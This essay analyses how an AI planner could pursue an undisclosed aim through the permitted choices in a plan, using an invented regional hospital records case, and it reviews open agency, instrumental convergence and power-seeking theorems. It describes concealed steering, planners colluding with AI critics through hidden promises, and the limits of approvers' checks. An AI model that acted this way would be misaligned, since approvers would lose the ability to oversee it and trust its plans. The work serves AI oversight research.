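# How an AI planner could pursue a concealed goal through the permitted content of its plan

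## Planners, approvers and checks on plans

An AI planner is an AI system that writes a plan for others to carry out. The plan might cover a drug trial, a factory, a software migration or a research programme. Someone gives the planner a brief, meaning the task and its stated requirements, and the planner returns a deliverable, which consists of the plan and any designs, code and explanations the brief calls for. An approver then accepts or rejects the deliverable. The approver can be an official, a committee, an AI system that evaluates plans, or a combination of these.

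Part of the appeal of this kind of planner for AI safety is that it changes nothing until somebody agrees to its plan. But the planner might have a concealed goal, an aim that affects which plan it writes and that it does not disclose to the approver. An approver who cannot inspect this aim can only inspect the plan, and a very capable system's plan may be too intricate for anyone to follow in full. One proposed safeguard is to reject any plan that gathers power, resources or protection for the AI, on the theory that almost any hidden goal would require them. This does not address a planner that gathers none of these and pursues its goal through the ordinary, permitted content of the plan.

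### The open agency model

Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) sets out an influential version of this division of labour. In an open agency, people prompt several generative models (models that produce text, designs or images on request) with a goal, and the models return a range of plans, most of which nobody will use. Separate critics, chosen to differ from one another, compare the plans and help to select one. Other agents, each specialised in some task, carry out the chosen plan in small steps under budgets and schedules, while independent monitors report on progress so that people can revise the plan. Drexler was arguing against the picture of a unitary agent, his term for one powerful system that has its own goals, plans in private and then acts on the plan itself. His *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) restates the scheme and explicitly puts humans in charge of the choice,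 with AI systems competing to point out problems and discuss options.

The scheme suits jobs that already involve many trades and a long timetable, such as building a factory or developing a drug. Drexler also gives a smaller example, travel planning, where the only action at the end is making the reservations.

The model divides work by role, and Drexler notes that any role, including the planner's, could go to an arbitrarily capable system. The scheme therefore doesn't ensure that approvers can match the planner's ability. It also doesn't require anyone to trust the planner. Drexler thinks that plain language models are not goal-seeking agents, though he grants that they can simulate characters who are, and his safety argument allows for components that try to deceive. The structure is supposed to provide protection through diverse critics, tasks with limits on time and money, and execution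 in increments that leave room to change course.

Approvers contribute little information to a plan by choosing it. One commenter on the proposal calculated that if approvers could read four billion plans and pick the best, their choice would carry about 32 bits of information (log₂(4 × 10⁹) ≈ 32), or four bytes. A plan for an advanced task runs to kilobytes at least. Approvers supply more information when they return drafts with comments, and the calculation doesn't measure how well they spot faults. Still, the planner mostly decides whatever the brief and the facts leave open.

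There is also an old disagreement about how far planning can be separated from execution. Critics say that handing over a plan is itself an action, and that the people who read it are already part of carrying it out. Defenders answer that a system can search for plans that would work without ranking them by what will happen when somebody reads them. Both seem right, about different systems. A planner with no aim beyond the brief can behave like the search tool the defenders describe, but a planner with a concealed goal depends on what happens after approval, so it has a reason to choose plans for their effect on the approver.

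### Whether approvers can check a superhuman plan

Some plans are too long for an approver to check, but a harder case is a plan the approver can read in full without being able to foresee its effects. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, expects this to be the normal case for the plans that matter most. He argues that a system that is better than people in some domain searches options they never consider, and that the consequences of its output depend on a world nobody fully understands. People would turn to such a system for a hard task because it can work out which sequence of actions leads to the result when they cannot. A system whose plans they could fully trace in advance would be much weaker than they are in that domain. He concludes that humans cannot check any "pivotal" output of such a system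 and then safely use it, where pivotal means powerful enough to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous AI.

His example is a thirteenth-century reader looking at the design of an air conditioner. The drawings hide nothing, but the reader does not know the physics that the machine relies on, so he will not predict that cold air comes out.

The step from "people can follow the plan" to "the system is weaker than people" looks too strong, because checking is often much easier than finding. Plenty of people can verify a proof or a solved sudoku that they could never have produced. But this works only when someone has stated exactly what counts as correct. An approver of a plan that will run for years wants to know its overall effects, and nobody has a complete list of those to check. So approvers can often check particular properties of a plan but rarely everything it will do. This weaker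 claim applies well below the pivotal level that Yudkowsky had in mind.

Drexler accepts that the process that produces a plan may be opaque, and that models working on a design may exchange messages no human can read. But the planner has to give other agents instructions for concrete actions, and he thinks this guarantees a basic form of interpretability. Evaluators can then favour proposals with clear explanations that survive scrutiny, and consider rejecting those that are poorly explained. He suggests using such systems for important but bounded work in engineering design, strategic planning and adversarial testing, to build up defences before any hostile system can act.

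The air conditioner is an awkward case for the first half of this reply. Its design is fully external, and a competent workshop could follow every instruction, yet the reader would still be surprised by the result. An approver can learn from readable steps what people will do, but not what will happen as a result. The second half does better, because a good explanation could teach the missing physics. But the planner also writes the explanation, so someone else has to test it, and for a very advanced plan the tester is unlikely to be human. In the discussion under Drexler's post, one defender of the model considered a plan for nanotechnology to reverse ageing. The defender guessed that it would contain terabytes of machine instructions, and conceded that humans could not check any of it and would need other AIs to do so.

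The dispute then becomes whether the AI critics would collude with the planner. Yudkowsky thinks they might. A system designing a nanomachine could hide a promise in the design that only a superhuman checker would notice, offering the checker a share of the outcome if it approves the design. More generally, he expects sufficiently advanced systems to reach agreements by reasoning about one another's code, though he doesn't extend this prediction to human-level intelligences. Drexler answers with a list of conditions adapted from one of his earlier technical reports. Collusion is easy among a few similar actors who communicate freely, meet repeatedly and can succeed even if some refuse to join, but hard among many dissimilar actors who have conflicting objectives and limited communication, make each decision in isolation and fail if even one defects. He adds that ordinary engineering already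 favours the conditions that make collusion hard, since people who want good answers will want varied proposers and adversarial critics.

This is a reasonable argument that designers can make collusion difficult, but a given panel of evaluators may not meet its conditions. Several copies of one model with different instructions would share a history and much else, and Drexler lists similarity among the things that help collusion. Even an honest and very capable critic mostly looks for faults, such as missed requirements, understated costs and dangers the plan would create. Comparing rival plans is a different kind of check, with its own limits. To cover what these checks miss, approvers need some condition they can apply to a plan that neither they nor their critics completely understand.

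### Convergent behaviour and invariants

An invariant is a condition that every approved plan must satisfy and that an approver can check without understanding how the plan works. In bookkeeping, for example, an auditor can confirm that the debits equal the credits without knowing anything about the company's business. For plans, "the total cost stays under the ceiling" and "no step gives the planner a password" are both invariants.

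*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), by David Dalrymple (who writes as davidad), proposes a far more ambitious form of this idea. People would build a formal model of the world that they themselves understand, then identify a set of features of possible futures such that keeping all of them near zero makes an existential catastrophe unlikely. Before anyone deployed a policy, software would have to prove bounds on how it performs against these requirements. The proof would concern what the policy does in the model, so it wouldn't matter whether a bad policy came from a goal learnt wrongly in training or from deliberate deception. People hope to get this kind of guarantee from an invariant because it doesn't depend on reading the system's motives. The proof holds only relative to the specification and the world model, which is a large qualification, and davidad has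 since marked the draft as largely outdated by his later programme, Safeguarded AI.

Most invariants rule out one kind of harm, and an approver who doesn't know the planner's goal doesn't know which kinds to rule out. The theory of convergent behaviour suggests that the approver could instead rule out conduct that is useful for almost any goal, such as gaining resources, gaining influence or avoiding shutdown. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in the proceedings of an AI conference in 2008, argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives and defined them as present "unless explicitly counteracted". His later *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) begins with the example of a robot that values only winning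 games of chess. Such a robot would have reason to avoid being switched off, because it could then win no more games, and to acquire computing power, because that would help it win more.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, and stated it more carefully. Some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own cognition, better technology, and resources. Even an agent with a modest goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips, might keep acquiring resources afterwards to recount them, as long as the extra checking doesn't interfere with anything else it cares about. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential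 Risk?*, makes the same kind of incentive central to the case for worrying about AI, arguing that highly capable agents with problematic objectives would plausibly have instrumental reasons to seek power over humans.

Bostrom describes likelihoods throughout, and he lists exceptions. For example, an agent that can't easily gather resources may find the effort not worth it, and an agent may alter its own goals if doing so wins the trust of others. So convergence describes what to expect from most agents, and a particular planner could be an exception.

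Combining the two ideas gives an invariant that rejects any plan that shows convergent behaviour. Its first advantage is that the approver needn't know the planner's goal. Bostrom notes that convergence may let people predict some aspects of a superintelligence's behaviour even if they "know virtually nothing" about its final goals. An approver can turn that prediction into a test, because a planner whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to calculate decimals of pi would both have use for money and computers.

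The approver needs to work out what the AI would hold or control once others had carried out the plan: funds, computing power, access to systems, copies of itself, authority over people, or protection from being switched off. This doesn't require knowing how the plan works, and in simple cases it is closer to an audit than to a scientific review. An approver who could not explain why a chemical process works could still notice that the plan leaves the AI in charge of the plant. The same test would work for a hospital or a satellite network, which matters to an approver who sees plans from many fields.

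The invariant needs careful wording. Bostrom warns that convergence predicts an agent's aims but not its specific actions, since it might pursue resources in ways that do not readily occur to people. A list of forbidden moves would therefore miss some, so a sensible invariant describes the position that results from the plan. The invariant also cannot cover everything Bostrom counts as convergent. His list includes better technology, which most planners are asked to supply, and nearly every useful plan gathers some resources, because factories cost money. The check has to separate what the task needs from what the AI would gain, and a planner with a plausible story about the task could blur that line. It is a separate claim, with its own argument, that such a check would be enough for approvers to ignore the rest of the plan.

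### The hospital records example

From here on, this report uses one invented example. A regional health authority runs fourteen hospitals whose records systems cannot read one another's files, so patients who move between hospitals arrive with printouts. The authority asks an AI planner to design one records system for the whole region. Any clinician with permission must be able to open any patient's record. The system must comply with privacy law, keep working through a network failure and stay within a fixed budget, and the hospitals must be able to move to it within three years.

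The planner delivers the technical design, a timetable for the move, draft contracts for suppliers, code for converting old records, and a report that sets out the main options and recommends one. The approver is the authority's board, helped by two evaluating systems. One tests the plan for cost, security and legal compliance, and the other looks for convergent behaviour. Nobody on the board has designed a records system of this size. Hospital staff, outside contractors and some software agents will build whatever the board approves.

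The planner's concealed goal is for every hospital in the world, and eventually every other system that handles health data, to use one data format, Format A. A data format here is a set of rules for how a computer structures and labels the contents of a patient's record. Format A and its rival, Format B, are both public standards that no company owns. Competent engineers disagree about which is better, and a system built on either could meet every requirement in the brief. The planner has all this information and can roughly predict what the board and the two evaluating systems will check for.

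The example deliberately uses a mundane goal. The choice of data format injures no patient, so the case is distinct from sabotage. The example does not assume that any existing system has such a goal. The authority would still have reason to object if it found out, since it asked for a records system and did not ask the planner to decide which format the world should use.

The planner intends the records system to work and to meet the brief. It does not ask for money, access to the hospitals' networks, copies of itself, a maintenance contract or a part in later phases. Its involvement ends when it hands over the documents.

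## What it means to pursue a concealed goal through a plan's permitted content

The hospital planner breaks no rule, and the health authority gets the records system it asked for, so it isn't obvious what the planner has done wrong. The brief left the data format open, so any complete design had to choose one. A definition has to distinguish this planner from one that chose Format A for ordinary reasons.

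A planner pursues a concealed goal through the permitted content of its plan when three conditions hold:

1. The plan meets the brief and breaks no rule. It therefore belongs to the acceptable set, which contains all the plans that would meet the brief and pass every check.
2. The planner has an aim beyond the brief, and with the brief held fixed it would have written a different plan had that aim been different.
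3. The planner does not disclose this influence to the approver.

If only one design could meet the brief, the planner would have nothing to choose and its aim would make no difference.

The counterfactual in the second condition can be tested by changing the planner's aim from "Format A everywhere" to "Format B everywhere" while keeping the brief, the facts and the checks the same. The hospital planner would then deliver an equally competent design built on Format B. If P(b, g) is the plan that a planner with the further aim g writes for brief b, and g′ is the replacement aim, then P(b, g) and P(b, g′) are different plans, but both are in the acceptable set. A planner whose further aim did not affect its work would write the same plan under either aim, and would fail the test.

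AI planners usually involve some randomness, so the comparison is between the probabilities of a choice under each aim. A planner that picks Format A in 95 runs out of 100 under one aim and in 5 under the other is responding to the aim, though a single pair of runs might not show it. The difference also has to serve the aim. Changing a planner's goal might alter the wording of an appendix by accident, and that would not count as pursuing the goal.

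Experimenters can run a version of this test when they supply the aim themselves. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes 100 pairs of tasks. Within each pair, the user's request stays the same, and only a hidden directive in the system prompt (the developer's instructions, which the model receives before the request) and a matching example of reasoning change. One directive is harmless, such as using only metric units, and the other is harmful, such as pushing a fictional investment product. The researchers sampled four reasoning traces per task and condition from each of eight models. Because so little else varies, they can attribute a consistent difference to the directive. To change an aim that arose in training, experimenters would have to train another model rather than edit a prompt, and that model might differ in other ways too.

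### Identifying the outcome a planner is after

The goal swap needs a guess about what the goal is. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) keeps the goal fixed and varies what the agent's actions achieve. On this account, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. Alice waters her plants, but she wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends them to grow.

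Suppose the hospital planner values each design at 10 for meeting the brief and values the worldwide spread of Format A at a further 5. Its Format A design is worth 15 to it and a Format B design is worth 10. Now suppose a treaty will move every hospital in the world to Format A within ten years, whatever this board approves. The Format B design rises to 15 and the planner loses its reason to prefer the other one. The general condition is

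E[U | chosen plan] ≤ E[U | alternative plan, with the outcome guaranteed],

where U is whatever the agent values and E is the expected amount of it. Ward and colleagues also require that the guaranteed outcomes include nothing superfluous, which keeps mere side effects out. Necessary steps towards an intended result do count. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, and by the same reasoning the hospital planner intends the board's approval as a means to spreading the format.

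Other definitions of intent might not cover the planner. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports a test by Ashton, a co-author, under which an AI system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. The hospital planner takes no part after the handover, so it may never observe which format the hospitals use. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) words the observation requirement as being able to recognise the outcome when it happens, which the planner could satisfy. The looser wording seems better, because people write wills to bring about results they will never see.

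Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their test, for observers who don't know what the agent values. The observer guarantees an outcome and watches whether the agent changes course. They apply this to CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin that normally sits at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of one trained agent, it still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for going there. In another demonstration, they told the language model GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at yellow fruit until the user said the word and then stopped, but it kept hinting when the user said "apple".

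The behavioural test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. A naive reading is that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may instead have made the model recognise what the text was, or shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. News of a treaty would create a similar problem in the hospital case. If every hospital will soon use Format A, an honest planner has a new and good reason to recommend it, so an observer who meant only to fix one outcome would also have changed which design is best.

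### Power-seeking, sabotage, side effects and bias

Power-seeking is the most closely related concept. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, says that an AI has "gone rogue" when it engages in problematic power-seeking that neither its user nor its designer intended. His examples include resisting shutdown, taking unauthorised resources, manipulating users and misrepresenting its own motives. If the board asked the hospital planner whether it favoured a format and the planner lied, it would be misrepresenting its motives. If the board never asks, the planner can serve its goal while gaining nothing for itself, and it is much less clear that any of his examples applies.

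A planner that fails on purpose breaks the first condition. Some of the harmful directives in *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* instruct the model to introduce a subtle weakness into code, which may then look acceptable when it isn't. Whether a planner has underperformed depends on how the client wrote the brief. Suppose a Format B system would cost a tenth less, but the planner chooses Format A, which is still within budget. If the brief sets only a cost ceiling, the planner has met it and used the room left in the budget for its own purposes. If the brief requires the cheapest adequate system, the planner has underperformed.

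The test of intention distinguishes side effects from goals. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Destroying the car was not part of his reason, because he would still have lit the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. Likewise, a planner might choose Format A because its conversion tools handle the fourteen hospitals' old files better. The planner may foresee that this choice will help Format A spread without aiming for that result.

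A bias may have no aim behind it. A model can prefer a tool because the tool appeared more often in its training data, and coding models do show measurable preferences among service providers. One can distinguish such a habit from an aim by asking what the model would do if its usual choice worked against the supposed goal. Carroll and colleagues point to an account by Kenton and others in which agents are, roughly, systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. If choosing Format A in this region would cause all the neighbouring regions to adopt Format B, a planner with the goal of spreading Format A would switch its recommendation, while a model with a habit would still recommend Format A.

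For a single plan, the distinction may hardly matter to the board, which gets the same format either way. It matters more once somebody tries to correct the problem. If the board ruled out Format A for the first phase, a biased model might use something else, while a planner with the goal would have reason to look for a design that made a later switch easy. A planner whose only aim is to put Format A into its own plans falls awkwardly between the two. It doesn't care what happens afterwards, so in the example of the neighbouring regions it would look like a biased model.

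### Disclosure, and whether the approver must object

Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation by AI systems in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to behave in some way if doing so would raise its reward in training. Intent separates a systematic pattern from an accident. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to influence them, and it separates manipulation from persuasion. When people know about the influence, the system has persuaded them if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced them if they do not.

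*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) draws a similar distinction. Persuasion can work through reasons that a person consciously evaluates, while manipulation often hides the influencer's intentions or exploits weaknesses in judgement. The hospital planner only partly fits this description of manipulation. It hides its intention, but it may not exploit any weakness in the board's judgement or give the board a false belief about the records system. It only needs to be the one filling in what the brief left open. A planner can therefore steer through a plan's content without manipulation in the fuller sense, though it could use both.

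The disclosure condition concerns the goal's influence on a choice as well as the choice itself. The planner might openly report that the design uses Format A and give three sound engineering reasons. The board would then know about the choice but not why this planner made it. The condition also doesn't require deliberate secrecy. Carroll and colleagues define covertness by what the human is unaware of, and a planner that could not report its own aim would leave the board just as uninformed. They also admit that it is hard to say how much ignorance is too much, since people may not understand a system's decision procedure or its training, or may not know that a system is operating at all. For a plan, a workable standard is that the approver should learn which choices an aim outside the brief helped to decide.

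The definition covers some trivial cases. A planner that quietly follows a directive to use metric units has an undisclosed aim that changes the plan, but few clients would mind. A fourth condition, that the approver would object if told of the aim, could exclude such cases. Carlsmith uses a similar idea when it is unclear what an AI's designers intended. For his purposes, it is often enough to prevent behaviour that they would have strongly rejected after a little reflection. He adds that borderline cases tend to have lower stakes, though some might not.

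This condition is a problem because it depends on the approver's values. Carroll and colleagues find the same problem with including harm in a definition of manipulation, since people disagree about which influences are harmful. Whether the approver objects can also depend on how the question is put. The hospital board might not mind using Format A but might mind that the planner chose it in order to spread it around the world, even if the board would have picked Format A itself. The planner's conduct is the same whichever question the board is asked. It seems better to leave objection out of the definition and use it to judge how serious a case is. The metric planner then counts as a harmless instance of the same thing, and an approver who wants to hear only about serious instances can say which kinds of influence to report.

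### Three hard cases

The easiest of the hard cases is a planner that openly states its preference. Suppose it tells the board that it wants Format A to become universal, that this affected the design, and that a Format B system would also meet the brief. This planner has no concealed goal, however strong its preference. The board can accept the design, ask for the other one or hire someone else. A vague remark that "the design reflects certain preferences" wouldn't be enough, because the board wouldn't know what to reconsider.

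A concealed goal is harder to judge when it selects exactly the plan an honest planner would have written, as might happen if Format A really is slightly better for these hospitals. The goal still controlled the choice, because if it had been to spread Format B, the board would have received a Format B design. Similarly, a building inspector who takes a bribe to pass a sound building passes it because of the bribe, not because it is safe.

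The hospital planner may have had both reasons, and the account by Ward and colleagues covers this case. Their example is a donor who wants to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction, and who would keep her money if she could have only one of these. She intends all three. In the hospital case, suppose the Format A design is worth 11 on its merits and the Format B design 10, with the spread of Format A still worth 5. The planner then values the Format A design at 16. The Format B design would be worth 15 if the spread were guaranteed anyway, and 11 if only the better performance were. It matches the Format A design only when both are guaranteed, so the planner intended both. However, an observer who fixed only the spread of Format A would see no change in the recommendation and might wrongly conclude that the planner didn't intend the spread. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that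 checking every relevant combination of outcomes is infeasible in practice.

The last case is an AI that gains wide influence by lawful and cooperative means, as it would if a hundred health authorities adopted the planner's designs because they work well. Carlsmith doesn't count voluntary transfers of power to AI systems as a loss of control. He thinks that writing on alignment too often confuses the problem of stopping AIs from seeking power in unintended ways with the problem of ensuring a good outcome when they hold power that people gave them. One reader of his earlier essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, limited an objection to violent or unlawful takeovers and conceded that it did not address a peaceful handover. Another replied that people should be concerned about more than violence and lawbreaking.

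Under the definition, whether a planner is steering depends on its aim rather than on how much influence it has. A planner with the concealed goal has been steering since its first brief, when it had very little influence, whereas one with no aim beyond its hundred briefs isn't steering, however popular it becomes. It is less clear whether the authorities gave the planner its influence voluntarily, because they agreed to each design but had no opportunity to agree to the pattern. For Carlsmith, "voluntarily" excludes manipulation, so the answer depends on whether withholding the goal was manipulative.

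### Whether a planner trained on judged plans would care what they cause

All of this assumes that a planner might have aims about the world. One objection is that an ordinary planner would not. Developers would train it by having people or models judge its plans and rewarding the ones that score well. The judges would score each plan before anyone carried it out, so what happened to the hospitals would never affect the planner's reward. An ordinary chess program searches hard for strong moves but doesn't resist being switched off, because it evaluates only positions on the board. A planner could similarly rank plans only by their quality as plans. It would have to predict what hospital staff and suppliers would do, much as a chess program predicts its opponent's replies, but it could predict an outcome without aiming for it.

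A theorem by Ward and colleagues makes this objection precise. An agent can intend an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision, through that outcome, to something it values. If the planner values only its score, the path runs from the plan to the judges to the score, and does not include the format that hospitals use years later. The planner therefore cannot intend to spread Format A, provided that the diagram correctly describes what the planner values.

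People who expect advanced systems to acquire unintended goals dispute that proviso. Developers choose what to reward, but different aims can earn the same reward, and training may not determine which one the system acquires. The CoinRun agent is a small example. Training rewarded it for getting the coin, but the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so heading for the end earned the same reward. The agent learnt to head for the end. When experimenters varied the coin's position during training, the agent learnt to pursue the coin.

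A planner's judges could leave a similar gap. If they considered both formats acceptable, they would give full marks to a planner whose goal was "write plans that score well", "make the hospitals run well" or "make the hospitals run well on Format A". Accepting both formats lets the planner choose between them in its finished plan, but it also means that training doesn't discourage a preference for either. The CoinRun developers closed their gap by moving the coin, and a planner's developers could do the same for any preference they thought to test, but they are unlikely to think of every one.

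Some defenders of this view go further and argue that a system able to carry a multi-year project past unforeseen obstacles must be aiming at outcomes, and that training on behaviour alone will probably give it the wrong ones. They claim that current methods make a safe system unlikely, not that one is impossible. Critics reject the claim that such a system must be aiming at outcomes, for the reason the chess comparison suggests. Others doubt that a capable system's goals must be fixed, since those goals could refer to concepts that the system keeps refining with human feedback.

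Even if training doesn't determine the system's goal, the system won't necessarily acquire a goal about data formats, or about anything else beyond the judges. Carlsmith makes a related point that developers may instil bad motives by rewarding behaviour they have misjudged as good, but it is an open question which flaws in the rewards lead to which motives. For example, an AI that learns to cheat on its tasks won't necessarily want to take over the world.

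The objection also depends on how plans are judged. If developers score a planner partly on how earlier projects turned out, its reward does depend on what happens in the hospitals. Carroll and colleagues note that optimising over longer periods gives a system more opportunities to manipulate. They also think that training on human approval probably creates an incentive to win approval by any available means. A planner whose only goal was a high score might therefore choose whichever acceptable plan looked best to the board, without disclosing that it had chosen on that basis. It would then meet all three conditions, even though its goal concerned nothing beyond the board's vote.

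An aim can also come from a source other than the reward. Carroll and colleagues point out that language models can pick up manipulative behaviour by imitating human text. More directly, someone can write the aim into the system prompt, as in the experiments on hidden directives. A supplier with a stake in Format A could do that to a planner with no lasting goals of its own, and the plan would depend on the supplier's aim just as it would on a learnt one.

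The objection refutes the claim that any sufficiently capable planner must care what its plans cause. It is much less reassuring about a particular planner, because if the judges were indifferent between the formats, that planner would get the same training scores whether or not it cared about the formats.

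## The case for checking plans only for convergent behaviour

Suppose the health authority's board accepts that its planner may have an undisclosed aim, and that nobody can tell what the aim is. The board could scrutinise every choice in the deliverable, which would take experts it doesn't have. Or it could check the plan for convergent behaviour, review its quality as it would review a human contractor's work, and otherwise leave the planner's choices alone. The case for the cheaper option has four premises:

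1. Power helps with most goals, where power includes resources, influence and protection from shutdown.
2. Planners with such goals will therefore write power-seeking into their plans.
3. Harm that people cannot repair comes through their loss of power.
4. An approver can recognise power-seeking without knowing the planner's goal.

If all four are true, the check protects the board in two ways. Planners with dangerous goals reveal them in their plans, so the board can stop using those planners. If a planner with a concealed goal passes anyway, people can still undo whatever it arranged. This second protection would remain even if few planners sought power, because it depends on what the plan leaves people able to do.

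On this argument, some plans will pass the check and still turn out badly. If Format A proved a poor choice, the hospitals would lose time and money, but the authority would still have the staff, budget and legal standing to replace the format.

Most of the research behind the premises was done to estimate how likely an AI takeover is. A result can matter much more for that question than for the check, or much less.

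### Why power helps with most goals

Omohundro and Bostrom supported the first premise mainly with informal reasoning. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of it for Markov decision processes in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. These processes are simplified worlds with a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which moves it to another state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function gives every state a number for how much the agent values being there, and an optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects the most reward over time.

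For example, suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left branch leads to one end state, X. The right branch leads to a junction where the agent can choose Y or Z. The agent stays in whichever end state it reaches, and it is patient enough that only the end state matters. If the rewards for X, Y and Z are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the best end state is on the right two times in three. If the right branch led to ten end states, the best one would be on the right ten times in eleven.

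The theorem holds even if the rewards aren't independent, because its proof works by swapping them. For example, a reward function that gives 3 for X, 2 for Y and 1 for Z favours going left, but if the rewards of X and Y are swapped, going right is best. Every function that favours the left has a partner like this that favours the right, so those favouring the left can never outnumber those favouring the right. Of the six ways to assign the rewards 3, 2 and 1, two favour the left and four favour the right. Turner and colleagues prove that roughly the same result holds whenever the possibilities that one action opens up include a relabelled copy of those opened up by another. When they write that "most" reward functions favour an action, they mean that among the reshufflings of any given reward function, at least as many favour that action as favour the alternative.

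People worry about how this applies to shutdown. Models of this kind often represent a switched-off agent as permanently stuck in one state. An agent that stays on can usually reach more states, so most reward functions favour staying on.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)].

V\*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E takes the average over possible reward functions. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and is higher when the agent cares more about the future. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, and the fraction stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average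 of one draw. A state from which it can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. The 2/3 matches the probability in the small case because a uniform reward for X falls below any given level between 0 and 1 with a probability equal to that level, so the chance that X is worse than the better of Y and Z equals the average reward of the better one.

Turner and colleagues state limits to this result. It concerns optimal behaviour in a model, and they make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking by AI might become plausible. It also depends on how patient the agent is. An agent with γ = 0 looks only one step ahead, so it is as likely to go left as right at the fork. Finally, the theorem is only about keeping options open. Turner and colleagues extrapolate from it when they conjecture that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at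 the expense of others.

Later work has moved closer to real systems. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Krakovna and Kramar's argument that an agent whose learnt goal is compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. It also notes that Turner himself has argued that trained policies do not optimise reward.

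The first premise is therefore well supported as a claim about goals. A plan that gave the hospital planner a maintenance contract would leave it with more futures to choose from, and most goals would be at least as easy to achieve with the contract as without it. But the theorem counts possible goals and doesn't show how common each goal is among the planners that developers build.

### Whether planners would write power-seeking into plans

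The second premise must connect what would help a planner to what the planner writes. One argument for it rests mainly on the nature of plans rather than the planner's motives. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* paraphrases a conversation between its author and the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Most of the promising plans acquire resources, because resources make hard things easier. Most of these plans do so in ways that people would object to, because human values are complicated and a plan is unlikely to respect them by luck. On this view, even a system that only answers questions would tend to return power-seeking plans when the question is hard enough.

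One commenter tested the argument by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, including beating a chess grandmaster, solving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The reasoning has the same structure each time, but it clearly fails for chess, where programs win by finding good moves. So the argument needs an account of which tasks are hard enough for it to apply, and the conversation doesn't give one. Another commenter suggested that the danger depends on how difficult a task is and how entangled it is with the real world. A regional records system is very entangled, but ordinary firms design large computer systems without taking anything over, so designing one is probably among the safer tasks.

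The argument would also create a problem for the check, because if most workable plans gathered power for the AI, the board would have to reject most of the plans it received, including those from honest planners. Which plan the board receives also depends on how the planner searches and what other goals it has, so a ranked list alone doesn't determine it.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that discussions of convergence often run together:

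- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

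Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. So Goal Realization can be true of an agent that doesn't act on it. He accepts that most people pursue some money and power, while very few seek control over everyone else.

He thinks the theorem by Turner and colleagues does little to close these gaps. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where an agent must stay forever and can only do something like count sheep. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the world, so by the theorem's reasoning most reward functions favour going there. If agents would go, designers have an easy way to stop them from doing harm. If they wouldn't, because any sensible agent would see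 little difference between the states there, then counting states is a poor guide to how agents behave, including whether they avoid shutdown.

Thorstad's other main objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, whatever most reshufflings of those values would favour. He would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would mean that most reshufflings of his values favour a crime, but it wouldn't make him any more likely to commit one.

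An approver would be only partly right to defend reshuffling as the way to represent ignorance of the planner's goal. Nobody knows that goal, which is why this check exists, but the board knows something about where planners come from. Thorstad (2024) complains in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems, when the useful question is what will happen given their choices. When developers have trained a planner on thousands of judged plans, its goal is not a random draw from all possible goals.

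Thorstad's direct evidence about AI systems is less convincing. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is one model's answer to a hypothetical question, and a planner with a concealed goal would have reason to give the same answer. Thorstad himself remarks that a system hoping to disempower humanity would be unlikely to announce it.

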